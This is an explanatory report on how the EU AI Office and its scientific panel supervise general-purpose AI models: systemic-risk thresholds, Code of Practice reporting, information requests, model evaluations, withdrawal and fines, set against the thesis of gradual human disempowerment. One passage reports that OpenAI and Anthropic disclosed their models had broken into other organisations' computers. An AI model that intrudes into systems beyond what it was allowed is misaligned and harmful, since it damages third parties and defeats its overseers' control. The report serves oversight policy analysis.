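# The EU AI Office and its scientific panel as monitors of systemic AI risk

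## The supervisory bodies and the problem of gradual loss of human influence

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Until then, regulators in most places had issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The EU chose binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways or score them unfairly. It also sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk and makes companies label deepfakes. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The usual example is the large language models behind chatbots. As a regulation, the Act applies directly in all 27 member states, according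 to *EU AI Act*, an overview of enforcement by the law firm CMS.

The Act places extra duties on companies that make the most advanced of these models because it treats such models as a possible source of "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale danger from what the most capable models can do.

### The AI Office and the three advisory bodies

The AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. Its staff work for the European Commission, the EU's executive. It is the only one of the four EU-level bodies described here that makes decisions about those companies.

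The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency like ENISA, which deals with cybersecurity. *Article 3*, a page on the Commission's help site for the Act, defines the office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every mention of it in the law as a mention of the Commission. Any demand for documents that the office prepares, and any fine, therefore legally comes from the Commission. Article 64, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter VII*, requires the Commission to build up the EU's expertise in AI through the office and requires member states to make the office's work easier. The office supervises AI from within an institution that also aims to expand Europe's AI industry.

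The other three bodies advise.

- The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts in fields such as frontier AI, technical auditing and the effects of AI on society. It advises the AI Office and national authorities, and it can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, known as a qualified alert.
- The AI Board has one representative from each member state and advises the Commission on how to apply the Act.
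- The Advisory Forum brings in people from universities, civil society and industry, including small companies, and gives technical advice on matters such as standards.

The European Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of the panel and the forum, both appointed for two years. ENISA and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have permanent places in the forum. The AI Board is the body closest to national governments. According to the European Commission's *Article 65*, one of the national representatives chairs the board, but the AI Office prepares its agenda, runs its secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote.

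National authorities have their own powers, mostly over finished AI products. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a Commission press release carried by the Dutch site 1848, describes who enforces the bans and the transparency rules. The AI Office handles a product when one company made both the product and the model inside it, or when the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems used by the EU's own institutions, and national authorities handle the rest.

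### Models and systems, providers and deployers

That split depends on the distinctions between an AI model and an AI system, and between the company that supplies AI and the organisation that uses it.

Suppose a town council answers residents' questions about parking permits through a chatbot on its website. A large AI company trained the underlying language model. A software firm added a chat window, connected the model to the council's permit rules and sold the result under its own name. The language model is the general-purpose AI *model*, which can do many things but has no interface of its own. The chatbot is the AI *system*, which is the model plus an interface and whatever else makes it usable. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, normally count as systems for the same reason. The European Commission explains in its published answers on the Act that an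 agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface.

The AI company is the *provider* of the model because it developed the model and placed it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The software firm is the provider of the system, and the Act also calls it a *downstream provider* because it built the system on a model. The council is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. A resident who asks a chatbot at home to help with a letter of complaint is none of these, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

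The duties for general-purpose models fall on the AI company at the far end of this chain. The council decides whether to keep a clerk who understands the permit rules and can overrule the chatbot, and the AI Office's main powers don't cover that decision.

### When the rules took effect

The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules started later. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, gives 2 February 2025 as the starting date for the bans. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

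Nobody could enforce those duties for the first year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office spent that time helping companies comply, receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues", its preferred first step when it has questions about a model. The Commission announced the scientific panel's appointment on 1 June 2026. The panel had held its first meeting by 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained enforcement powers to demand information, obtain access to models and impose fines.

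Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. AI companies replace their leading models so often that this grace period probably applies to few of the models people now use most.

A second change in the summer of 2026 matters more for the council in the example. The EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, on which Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The law did not change the schedule for general-purpose models. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which contain the most detailed duties for deployers, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product. So for more than a year the EU will be enforcing its rules on the makers of models before its main rules on the organisations that use high-risk AI apply.

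### The thesis of gradual loss of human influence

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a fast event in which powerful AI systems slip out of human control and seize power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the newer, slower scenarios, lists fast accounts going back to 2008. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues proposed a slower route in January 2025 and published a conference version, *Position* (2025), that July. They call it "gradual disempowerment", a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work that gave people that influence.

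The argument starts with why large institutions serve people at all. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but in a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, first author Jan Kulveit gives the most weight to people's usefulness. States need workers who pay taxes, and they need most people to go along with their decisions. Firms need staff and customers, and a culture needs human minds to carry it on. This dependence gives people influence over institutions that no constitution spells out, and an institution that treats its people badly enough eventually suffers for it.

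AI makes institutions less dependent on people. If software does the work, a firm loses less when its staff are unhappy. If most tax revenue comes from the profits of automated companies, a government has less to gain from a healthy and educated population. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the loss of explicit control, through things like voting and consumer choice, from the loss of the implicit pressure to follow human preferences that came from needing people to take part. They add that AI can make existing faults worse, since an institution that already serves its users poorly may pursue the wrong aim much more effectively with better tools.

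The council's chatbot shows how small the steps could be. First it answers questions about permits. Later it drafts replies to appeals, and eventually it decides which appeals a clerk reads. Each step saves money, and residents may well get faster answers. After some years, though, the clerks who knew the rules well enough to overrule the software have retired, and the council has not replaced them. In one council this is a minor local problem, but the thesis concerns what happens when ministries, banks, employers and newspapers all make the same change.

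Kulveit's essay largely criticizes how people who hear the argument tend to look for a remedy in some other part of society. They expect the state to redistribute income if workers lose their bargaining power, democratic culture to hold the state to account if it becomes less responsive, and perhaps markets or regulation to correct culture if it drifts. Kulveit accepts that each reply is reasonable taken alone, but he objects that a falling need for people weakens all of these safeguards together, and that each failure puts more strain on the others. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, and why they class it as an existential risk.

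A single model that escaped control would have a maker, a version number and a date on which something went wrong, and someone could, at least in principle, shut it down. When humans lose influence gradually, every system may be doing what its operator wants, with no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no incident to report. The Commission's press release on enforcement lists examples of large-scale harm, including chemical and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, but it does not name gradual loss of influence among them. The fast and slow dangers can also make each other worse, and Kulveit concedes that the slow one matters most if a fast one doesn't come first.

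### An objection, and how far the answer goes

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, but he doubts that people as a whole would lose power. He argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the capital and receive the income from it. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax those wages heavily. AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to pay for.

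Davidson finds the thesis of gradual loss of human influence hardest to believe in the case of the state. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He concludes that in the convincing versions of the thesis, either the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want from them, or a small group of humans ends up with power. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

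Kulveit replied in the discussion below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from thirteenth-century customs offices. Early kings had a large say in what those offices collected and could spend the money, but the present king has little say in either. Kulveit expects something similar inside governments, where AI systems would serve the institution while the humans nominally in charge would approve what the systems produced.

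He also thinks ownership protects people less than Davidson thinks, because property rights hold only as long as a state enforces them. Another participant, replying on his behalf, added that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might.

The royal example is weaker than it looks because, as one reader objected, English kings did not lose their power through a slow and peaceful drift. Charles I was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way with those precedents in mind. David Duvenaud, another of the six authors, gives a better example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. This shows that owners can fall behind without anyone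 confiscating what they have. But the aristocracy fell behind other people, so the example only partly supports a claim about AI.

Neither side has measurements, and both rely on analogies and guesses about incentives. Davidson's objection seriously weakens the strongest form of the thesis, in which even presidents and chief executives end up powerless. It does much less to weaken the version that would concern a public supervisor, in which a small group of owners and officials keeps its influence while everyone else, including most Europeans, loses theirs. Davidson himself accepts that this could happen without anyone setting out to seize power.

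He has a further argument, and this one bears directly on oversight. Because the process is slow, he thinks, people will understand it far better once it is under way and can respond then, perhaps with AI to help them, so most of the work can wait. Kulveit's essay contains a reply of sorts: by the time very capable AI exists, weaker AI will already have spread through the institutions that create it and changed their incentives. I̶t̶

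 follows that waiting is safe only if somebody is watching in the meantime and can tell ordinary automation from a loss of control over it. In the EU the closest thing to such a watcher is the AI Office, and its work begins with individual models.

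## Which models are watched and what their providers must report

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, though the Act exempts some open-source providers. The AI Office can learn little from these documents about whether a model endangers society. It gets that information from a much smaller group of providers, those whose models the Act classes as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model outside that class can be used in thousands of products without its provider ever sending the office a risk assessment.

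### Capability and training compute

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the class because it has "high-impact capabilities" or because the Commission designates it. The Commission's *Recital 111* explains high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. (Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no duties.) The standard therefore rises each time a leading company releases a better model.

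Comparing a new model with the best existing ones takes time, and some of what a model can do becomes clear only after people start using it. So the Act also considers the amount of computation used in training, which a company can work out in advance. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

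Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. To process one token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

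| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1 trillion, of which 30 billion are active for any one token | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |

The last row describes a common design in which the model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Only those active parameters enter the formula, so a model with a very large total parameter count can fall well below the threshold.

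The formula covers the main training run, but the threshold applies to cumulative compute. Recital 111 includes compute used before release to make the model more capable, such as for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model used another model of the same size to generate 6 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. Under the recital's wording, the model now exceeds the threshold, although its size and the amount of training text are unchanged.

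### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or after "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. The second possibility matters more in practice. The 120-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold only after about 13.9 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens, but its developer chose the model's size and the amount of data long before that. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the same reason, that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing resources upfront. The AI Office should therefore learn of most large models before they are finished.

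The provider can argue in the notification that its model shouldn't be in the class. Article 52 allows this as an exception, and the provider must show that the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the Commission's guidelines require the argument to rest on what the model can do. A company that used a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model might succeed. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

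If the Commission learns of a model that the provider should have reported, it can designate the model itself. It can also designate other models, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* presents the alerts as an addition to the AI Office's own monitoring. The alerts are useful because outsiders can't see how much compute a company has used and can only estimate it from what the company publishes or how the model performs.

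A provider whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

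### What training compute misses

Compute is an input to training, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. But each change takes a formal legal act, so the threshold will tend to lag behind the technology.

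The threshold also leaves out what happens after training. Many recent models give better answers with more computing time per question, and a model can do more if it can search the web or run programs. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold will also cover more and more ordinary models. A model just above 10^25 may be well behind the most advanced models, in which case its provider has grounds for a rebuttal.

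The training-compute presumption does not account for how a model is used, which is its most serious omission for assessing the loss of human influence. Two models trained with the same compute count the same under it, even if one has a few hundred users and the other drafts letters for half the ministries in Europe. The Annex XIII criteria partly address this. Recital 111 lists several of them: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The European Commission says in its published answers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which is most relevant to models that companies build into AI agents.

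So the Commission could designate the 100-billion-parameter model in the table's first row, at 9 × 10^24 operations, if enough public bodies and businesses used it. The Commission would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. This part of classification is the most relevant to the gradual loss of human influence, because it takes account of a model's place in society. Still, a user count measures how widely a model has spread and indicates little about how much its users depend on it. A ministry counts as one business user whether it uses a model to check its officials' drafts or has replaced those officials with it.

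### The duties of Article 55

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 adds four duties. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the text as *Article 55* on its website of the Act.

- The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from the use of the model.
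- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

In Article 55, only the duty on serious incidents expressly requires providers to send anything to the AI Office. If a company tested its model thoroughly and wrote up a worrying result, Article 55 alone wouldn't require it to share that document with the office. The office relies on the Code of Practice for regular risk assessments.

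Providers must assess risks from the use of their models, so testing a model in isolation isn't enough if the danger lies in what customers do with it. But providers have limited knowledge of those customers and often reach them through a software firm, as with the council's parking chatbot. The provider may know how many requests the firm sends without knowing that a clerk used to answer them.

### Safety frameworks and model reports

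*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the documents signatories must produce to meet these duties and when they are due. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and manages systemic risk. A separate model report describes how the company applied the framework to a particular model.

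A framework must define tiers of risk, explain which tiers the company considers acceptable and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. For every risk with defined tiers, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions. These forecasts could be among the most useful information the AI Office receives, since they come from people who know the company's plans. The framework must also disclose whether and how outside bodies, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model.

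The framework also covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this part of the Code, distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must describe who holds each of them, so the AI Office knows whom to question if something goes wrong.

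To see how the deadlines work, suppose a signatory learns on 1 March 2027 that a planned model will pass the threshold and wants to release it on 20 April.

- It must notify the Commission by 15 March.
- It must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after the notification and no later than two weeks before release. If it notifies on the last permitted day, those limits fall on 12 April and 6 April, so it has until 6 April.
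- It must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, which here means by 13 April.

The office would then have one week with the framework before the public could use the model. It could spot an obvious gap in that time but could hardly test the company's reasoning. The Code doesn't require the office to approve a framework. A company that prepares early can submit its framework much sooner.

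Before release, the signatory must also complete a full risk assessment. It identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It describes this process to the AI Office in the model report. During the rest of the model's life, it runs lighter tests at points chosen beforehand, for example after a set period or a set amount of training compute, and monitors the model once it is on the market. When identifying risks, the signatory must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. A paper by the panel could therefore influence what companies examine even if the panel never issued an alert.

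At least every 12 months after release, signatories must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They must do so sooner if they have reason to think that something has materially undermined the framework, such as a serious incident or near miss, a change in how they develop models, or safeguards that have become less effective. The assessment must consider how customers use the signatory's models now and will probably use them over the next 12 months.

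This yearly look at how models are used is the part of the Code best suited to detecting a slow change. A company that noticed government customers handing over whole categories of decisions to its model could record the trend without waiting for an accident. The Code's list of risks determines whether it would have to. The Code's notification rule covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention the yearly assessment, so if a company concludes that its framework needs no change, its reasoning may stay in its files.

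### Serious-incident reports depend on an event

Serious incidents have a separate reporting schedule. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code gives signatories between 2 and 15 days to make their first report, depending on severity. They must then send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

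Signatories must monitor press coverage, research papers and incident databases, and give users, software firms and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. Samwald and colleagues also expect signatories to keep records before an incident occurs, because the information that explains it is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices the incident.

Companies may hesitate to report on themselves. The Code tries to reassure them by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, compares this with data breach notifications under EU privacy law, which don't automatically lead to a penalty. It leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The AI Office can hardly ignore an incident that reveals a serious breach of the Act, so some reluctance will probably remain.

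An incident report needs a timeline, a description of the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. The parking council from the previous section would have no date to enter in the timeline and no malfunction to trace to a cause. Its chatbot answered residents correctly and later sorted their appeals correctly, and its clerks retired one by one on ordinary pensions. The nearest thing to a harm is that nobody at the council can now tell whether the software applies the rules properly.

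If the chatbot wrongly rejected several thousand appeals and breached residents' fundamental rights, however, that could be a serious incident, and the report might reach the AI Office within days or weeks. The root-cause analysis could mention that no clerk was able to catch the error. The office would learn about the loss of oversight only as a detail of one town's failure. It would learn nothing about the councils where the software happened to work, even if they had lost their clerks in the same way. Incident reports can reveal a loss of control only where it has already caused damage that someone noticed.

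### Signatories and everyone else

Signing the Code is voluntary. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

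The number of companies that have signed the Code is a poor guide to how many send risk reports. The safety chapter matters only for the few that make the most advanced models, and several signatories are small firms that may never train one. The Code also allows exemptions from some reporting commitments for small and medium-sized companies.

Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list of signatories. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, from the time of the first signatures, reported Meta's complaint that the Code restricts innovation. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, aren't on the list either.

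The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a provider that doesn't sign must still demonstrate compliance with the Act through other means. Under Article 55, those means must be adequate, and the Commission assesses them. Non-signatories are expected to send the AI Office a report on how they intend to comply through EU SEND, the secure platform that the Commission also uses for notifications, frameworks, model reports and incident reports.

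A provider that does not sign the Code avoids its timetable. Article 55 still obliges it to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it has no fixed deadline, such as 2 or 15 days, for those reports and no set date for a safety framework. The AI Office has to judge whether each non-signatory's methods are good enough from the company's own explanation, which takes more effort than checking a document against a common template. Samwald and colleagues state that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

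### AI systems under the AI Office since the Omnibus

The AI Office supervises some AI systems as well as models, and the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave it a larger role in doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new wording of Article 75, which makes the office "exclusively competent" for systems on very large online platforms and search engines, and for systems built by the maker of the underlying model or a company in the same group. National authorities therefore no longer share the task of supervising a chatbot that an AI company builds on its own model and offers under its own name.

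Several kinds of system built by the model's own maker stay with other authorities:

- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery or medical devices
- high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- high-risk systems used in the administration of justice

These exceptions cover many of the areas where a state might come to depend on AI. A loss of human judgement would matter a great deal in courts, policing and power grids, and no single office in Brussels will oversee them together. The exceptions don't cover systems meant to influence voting. The Act lists these under the same heading as systems for the courts, but the exception mentions only the administration of justice. If the maker of a model also built a system for influencing votes, the AI Office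 would supervise it.

The AI Office has the investigative powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Under *Article 75a* (Future of Life Institute), its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to a system and explain how it works. Providers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents to the office, which passes the information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its representative is based. Few of these reports are likely before December 2027, when the main high-risk rules begin to apply.

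The AI Office's new remit mostly covers providers. Article 75 extends it to deployers only when the deployer also made the system or belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. If the parking council stopped using the software firm and bought a chatbot directly from the AI company, the AI Office would take over supervision of the chatbot's maker. A national authority would still supervise how the council used the chatbot.

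## How the AI Office requests information and what can follow

Companies keep much of what they learn about their models in internal files, but the AI Office can request this information. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test the model, ask the provider to change or withdraw it, and impose a fine. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in June 2026 that providers would have to answer requests, and give access to models where necessary, starting in August. The office sent its first requests that month, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

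### What the office may ask

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents it keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. For a model with systemic risk, these documents include records of how the provider tested the model and assessed its risks. The Commission can also request documents that the provider had no duty to send, such as the yearly review of its safety framework.

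Each question the AI Office asks has to relate to a duty in the Act, so the office couldn't demand that an AI company explain how its products are changing the civil service. But it could ask how the company assesses risks from the use of its model, since Article 55 requires such an assessment, and then ask what the company knows about its government customers.

The power also applies only to providers of general-purpose models. The office could ask the AI company behind the parking chatbot how many public bodies use its model and for what. If the company knows only its direct customer, the software firm, the office can't use Article 91 to ask that firm or the council.

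### From dialogue to deadline

Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. This can help the office write a more precise request by showing which documents exist and what the company calls them. It also lets the company explain itself before it faces a possible fine. The office can skip the dialogue, which makes sense if it suspects that the company would use the warning to alter or remove evidence. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs the information for its own tasks.

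The request must state:

- its legal basis and its purpose
- what information the Commission wants
- the period within which the provider must supply it
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

A request to the company in the parking example might cite the duty to assess risks from use, ask for every assessment since January that deals with public authorities, and allow four weeks for the reply. The four weeks are only an example, because Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for replies.

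The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a secondary law on how the Commission will use some of its powers over model providers, sets the procedure for deadlines. A time limit starts on the working day after the event that triggers it. When setting one, the Commission must consider the facts, the law and the interests of everyone concerned. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission must then consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. Companies reply digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. A file that won't open counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix it.

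Lawyers may answer on a company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. Even an honest but careless reply can lead to a fine. A large company may need to gather facts for its answer from research, security and sales teams that keep separate records.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office titled each one a "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a provider into thinking that it may decline to answer, as a company may when it receives a simple request under EU competition law. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that companies may also decline simple requests about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, though they risk a fine if they answer falsely. Article 91 contains no voluntary version for models, so the provider "shall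 supply the information requested", whatever the request is called.

### Testing the model itself

Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, to conduct its own evaluation of the model rather than rely on the company's written account. It can do this to check compliance, but only after it has requested information and found it insufficient. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.

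The implementing regulation describes what access to a model the office can request. Most customers use a model through an application programming interface, or API, which passes text from their program to the model and returns the answer. An evaluator with only API access sees the answer but may be unable to tell whether the model declined a dangerous request or a separate filter caught the answer. The Commission can therefore also demand the source code, the model's weights (its parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that.

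Access must still be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A study of how well a model handles letters from benefit claimants might not justify demanding a copy of its weights, which are usually the most valuable thing an AI company owns. The Commission must specify in its decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by what deadline, so that the provider can dispute the demand.

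A company could also obstruct an evaluation without refusing anything. If it allowed only ten questions an hour, an evaluator with 20,000 test questions would need more than 80 days. The Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. A company that could read the test questions could adjust the model to them before the evaluators had finished.

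The AI Office may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Finding suitable ones may be hard, because many people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. The European Commission's regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract with an AI company doesn't automatically rule an expert out. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

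Providers have their own reason to worry about outside experts, since anyone who has examined a company's weights and source code leaves with knowledge that a rival would pay for. The regulation requires experts to keep what they learn confidential and to maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing an expert. A provider can object that an expert lacks the independence or skill the Act requires, but it can't veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss the expert on those grounds only if the provider proves this "manifestly and unequivocally", which a company will rarely manage.

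The Commission is also preparing to test models on its own premises. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

Such tests work much better for some dangers than for others. Evaluators with full access can measure whether a model helps a user break into a computer network, how often it changes a user's mind, and whether it complies when someone tries to overrule it. None of these tests will detect the loss of the council's clerks, because their retirement didn't change the model.

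### Requested measures, up to withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to come into compliance, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SpringLex (2024) reproduces a recital that describes these requests as a way to enforce providers' duties. A provider that ignores a request risks the same fine as one that breaks the Act.

The Commission can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk at EU level. Because this power depends on what testing the model can reveal, it is better suited to dangers that evaluators can reproduce in a test environment.

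Withdrawal stops a provider from offering a model, and recall is meant to take it back from people who already have it. The two have much the same effect for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can cut off access. If anyone can download a model's weights, copies will stay on other people's machines after the provider removes the original.

Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as people come to depend on it. In the month the council launched its chatbot, residents could have gone back to telephoning the clerks. If the Commission ordered the underlying model switched off ten years later, with the clerks gone, the council would be unable to process appeals. The Commission would have to weigh the disruption to every public body in that position against a risk that is harder to see. The software firm might be able to switch to another company's model, but the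 council would be just as dependent as before.

If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can take the milder step of making them binding by decision. Under the European Commission regulation, it can also reopen a closed case if the provider has broken its commitments or given misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The last ground suits slowly developing risks fairly well, since a model that raised no concern in its first year might raise one after millions more people had come to rely on it.

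In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do this, it needs evidence of an apparent infringement of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. An AI agent attacking hospitals would qualify, but with a decline over ten years, it would be hard to show urgency at any given time.

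### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × annual worldwide turnover) and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that figure the percentage sets the limit.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum fine as share of turnover |
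|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

The limit is heaviest for small companies relative to their size, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. For comparison, etailment reports that in July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. The Commission could impose a fine that large under the AI Act only on a provider with a turnover of almost €30 billion or more.

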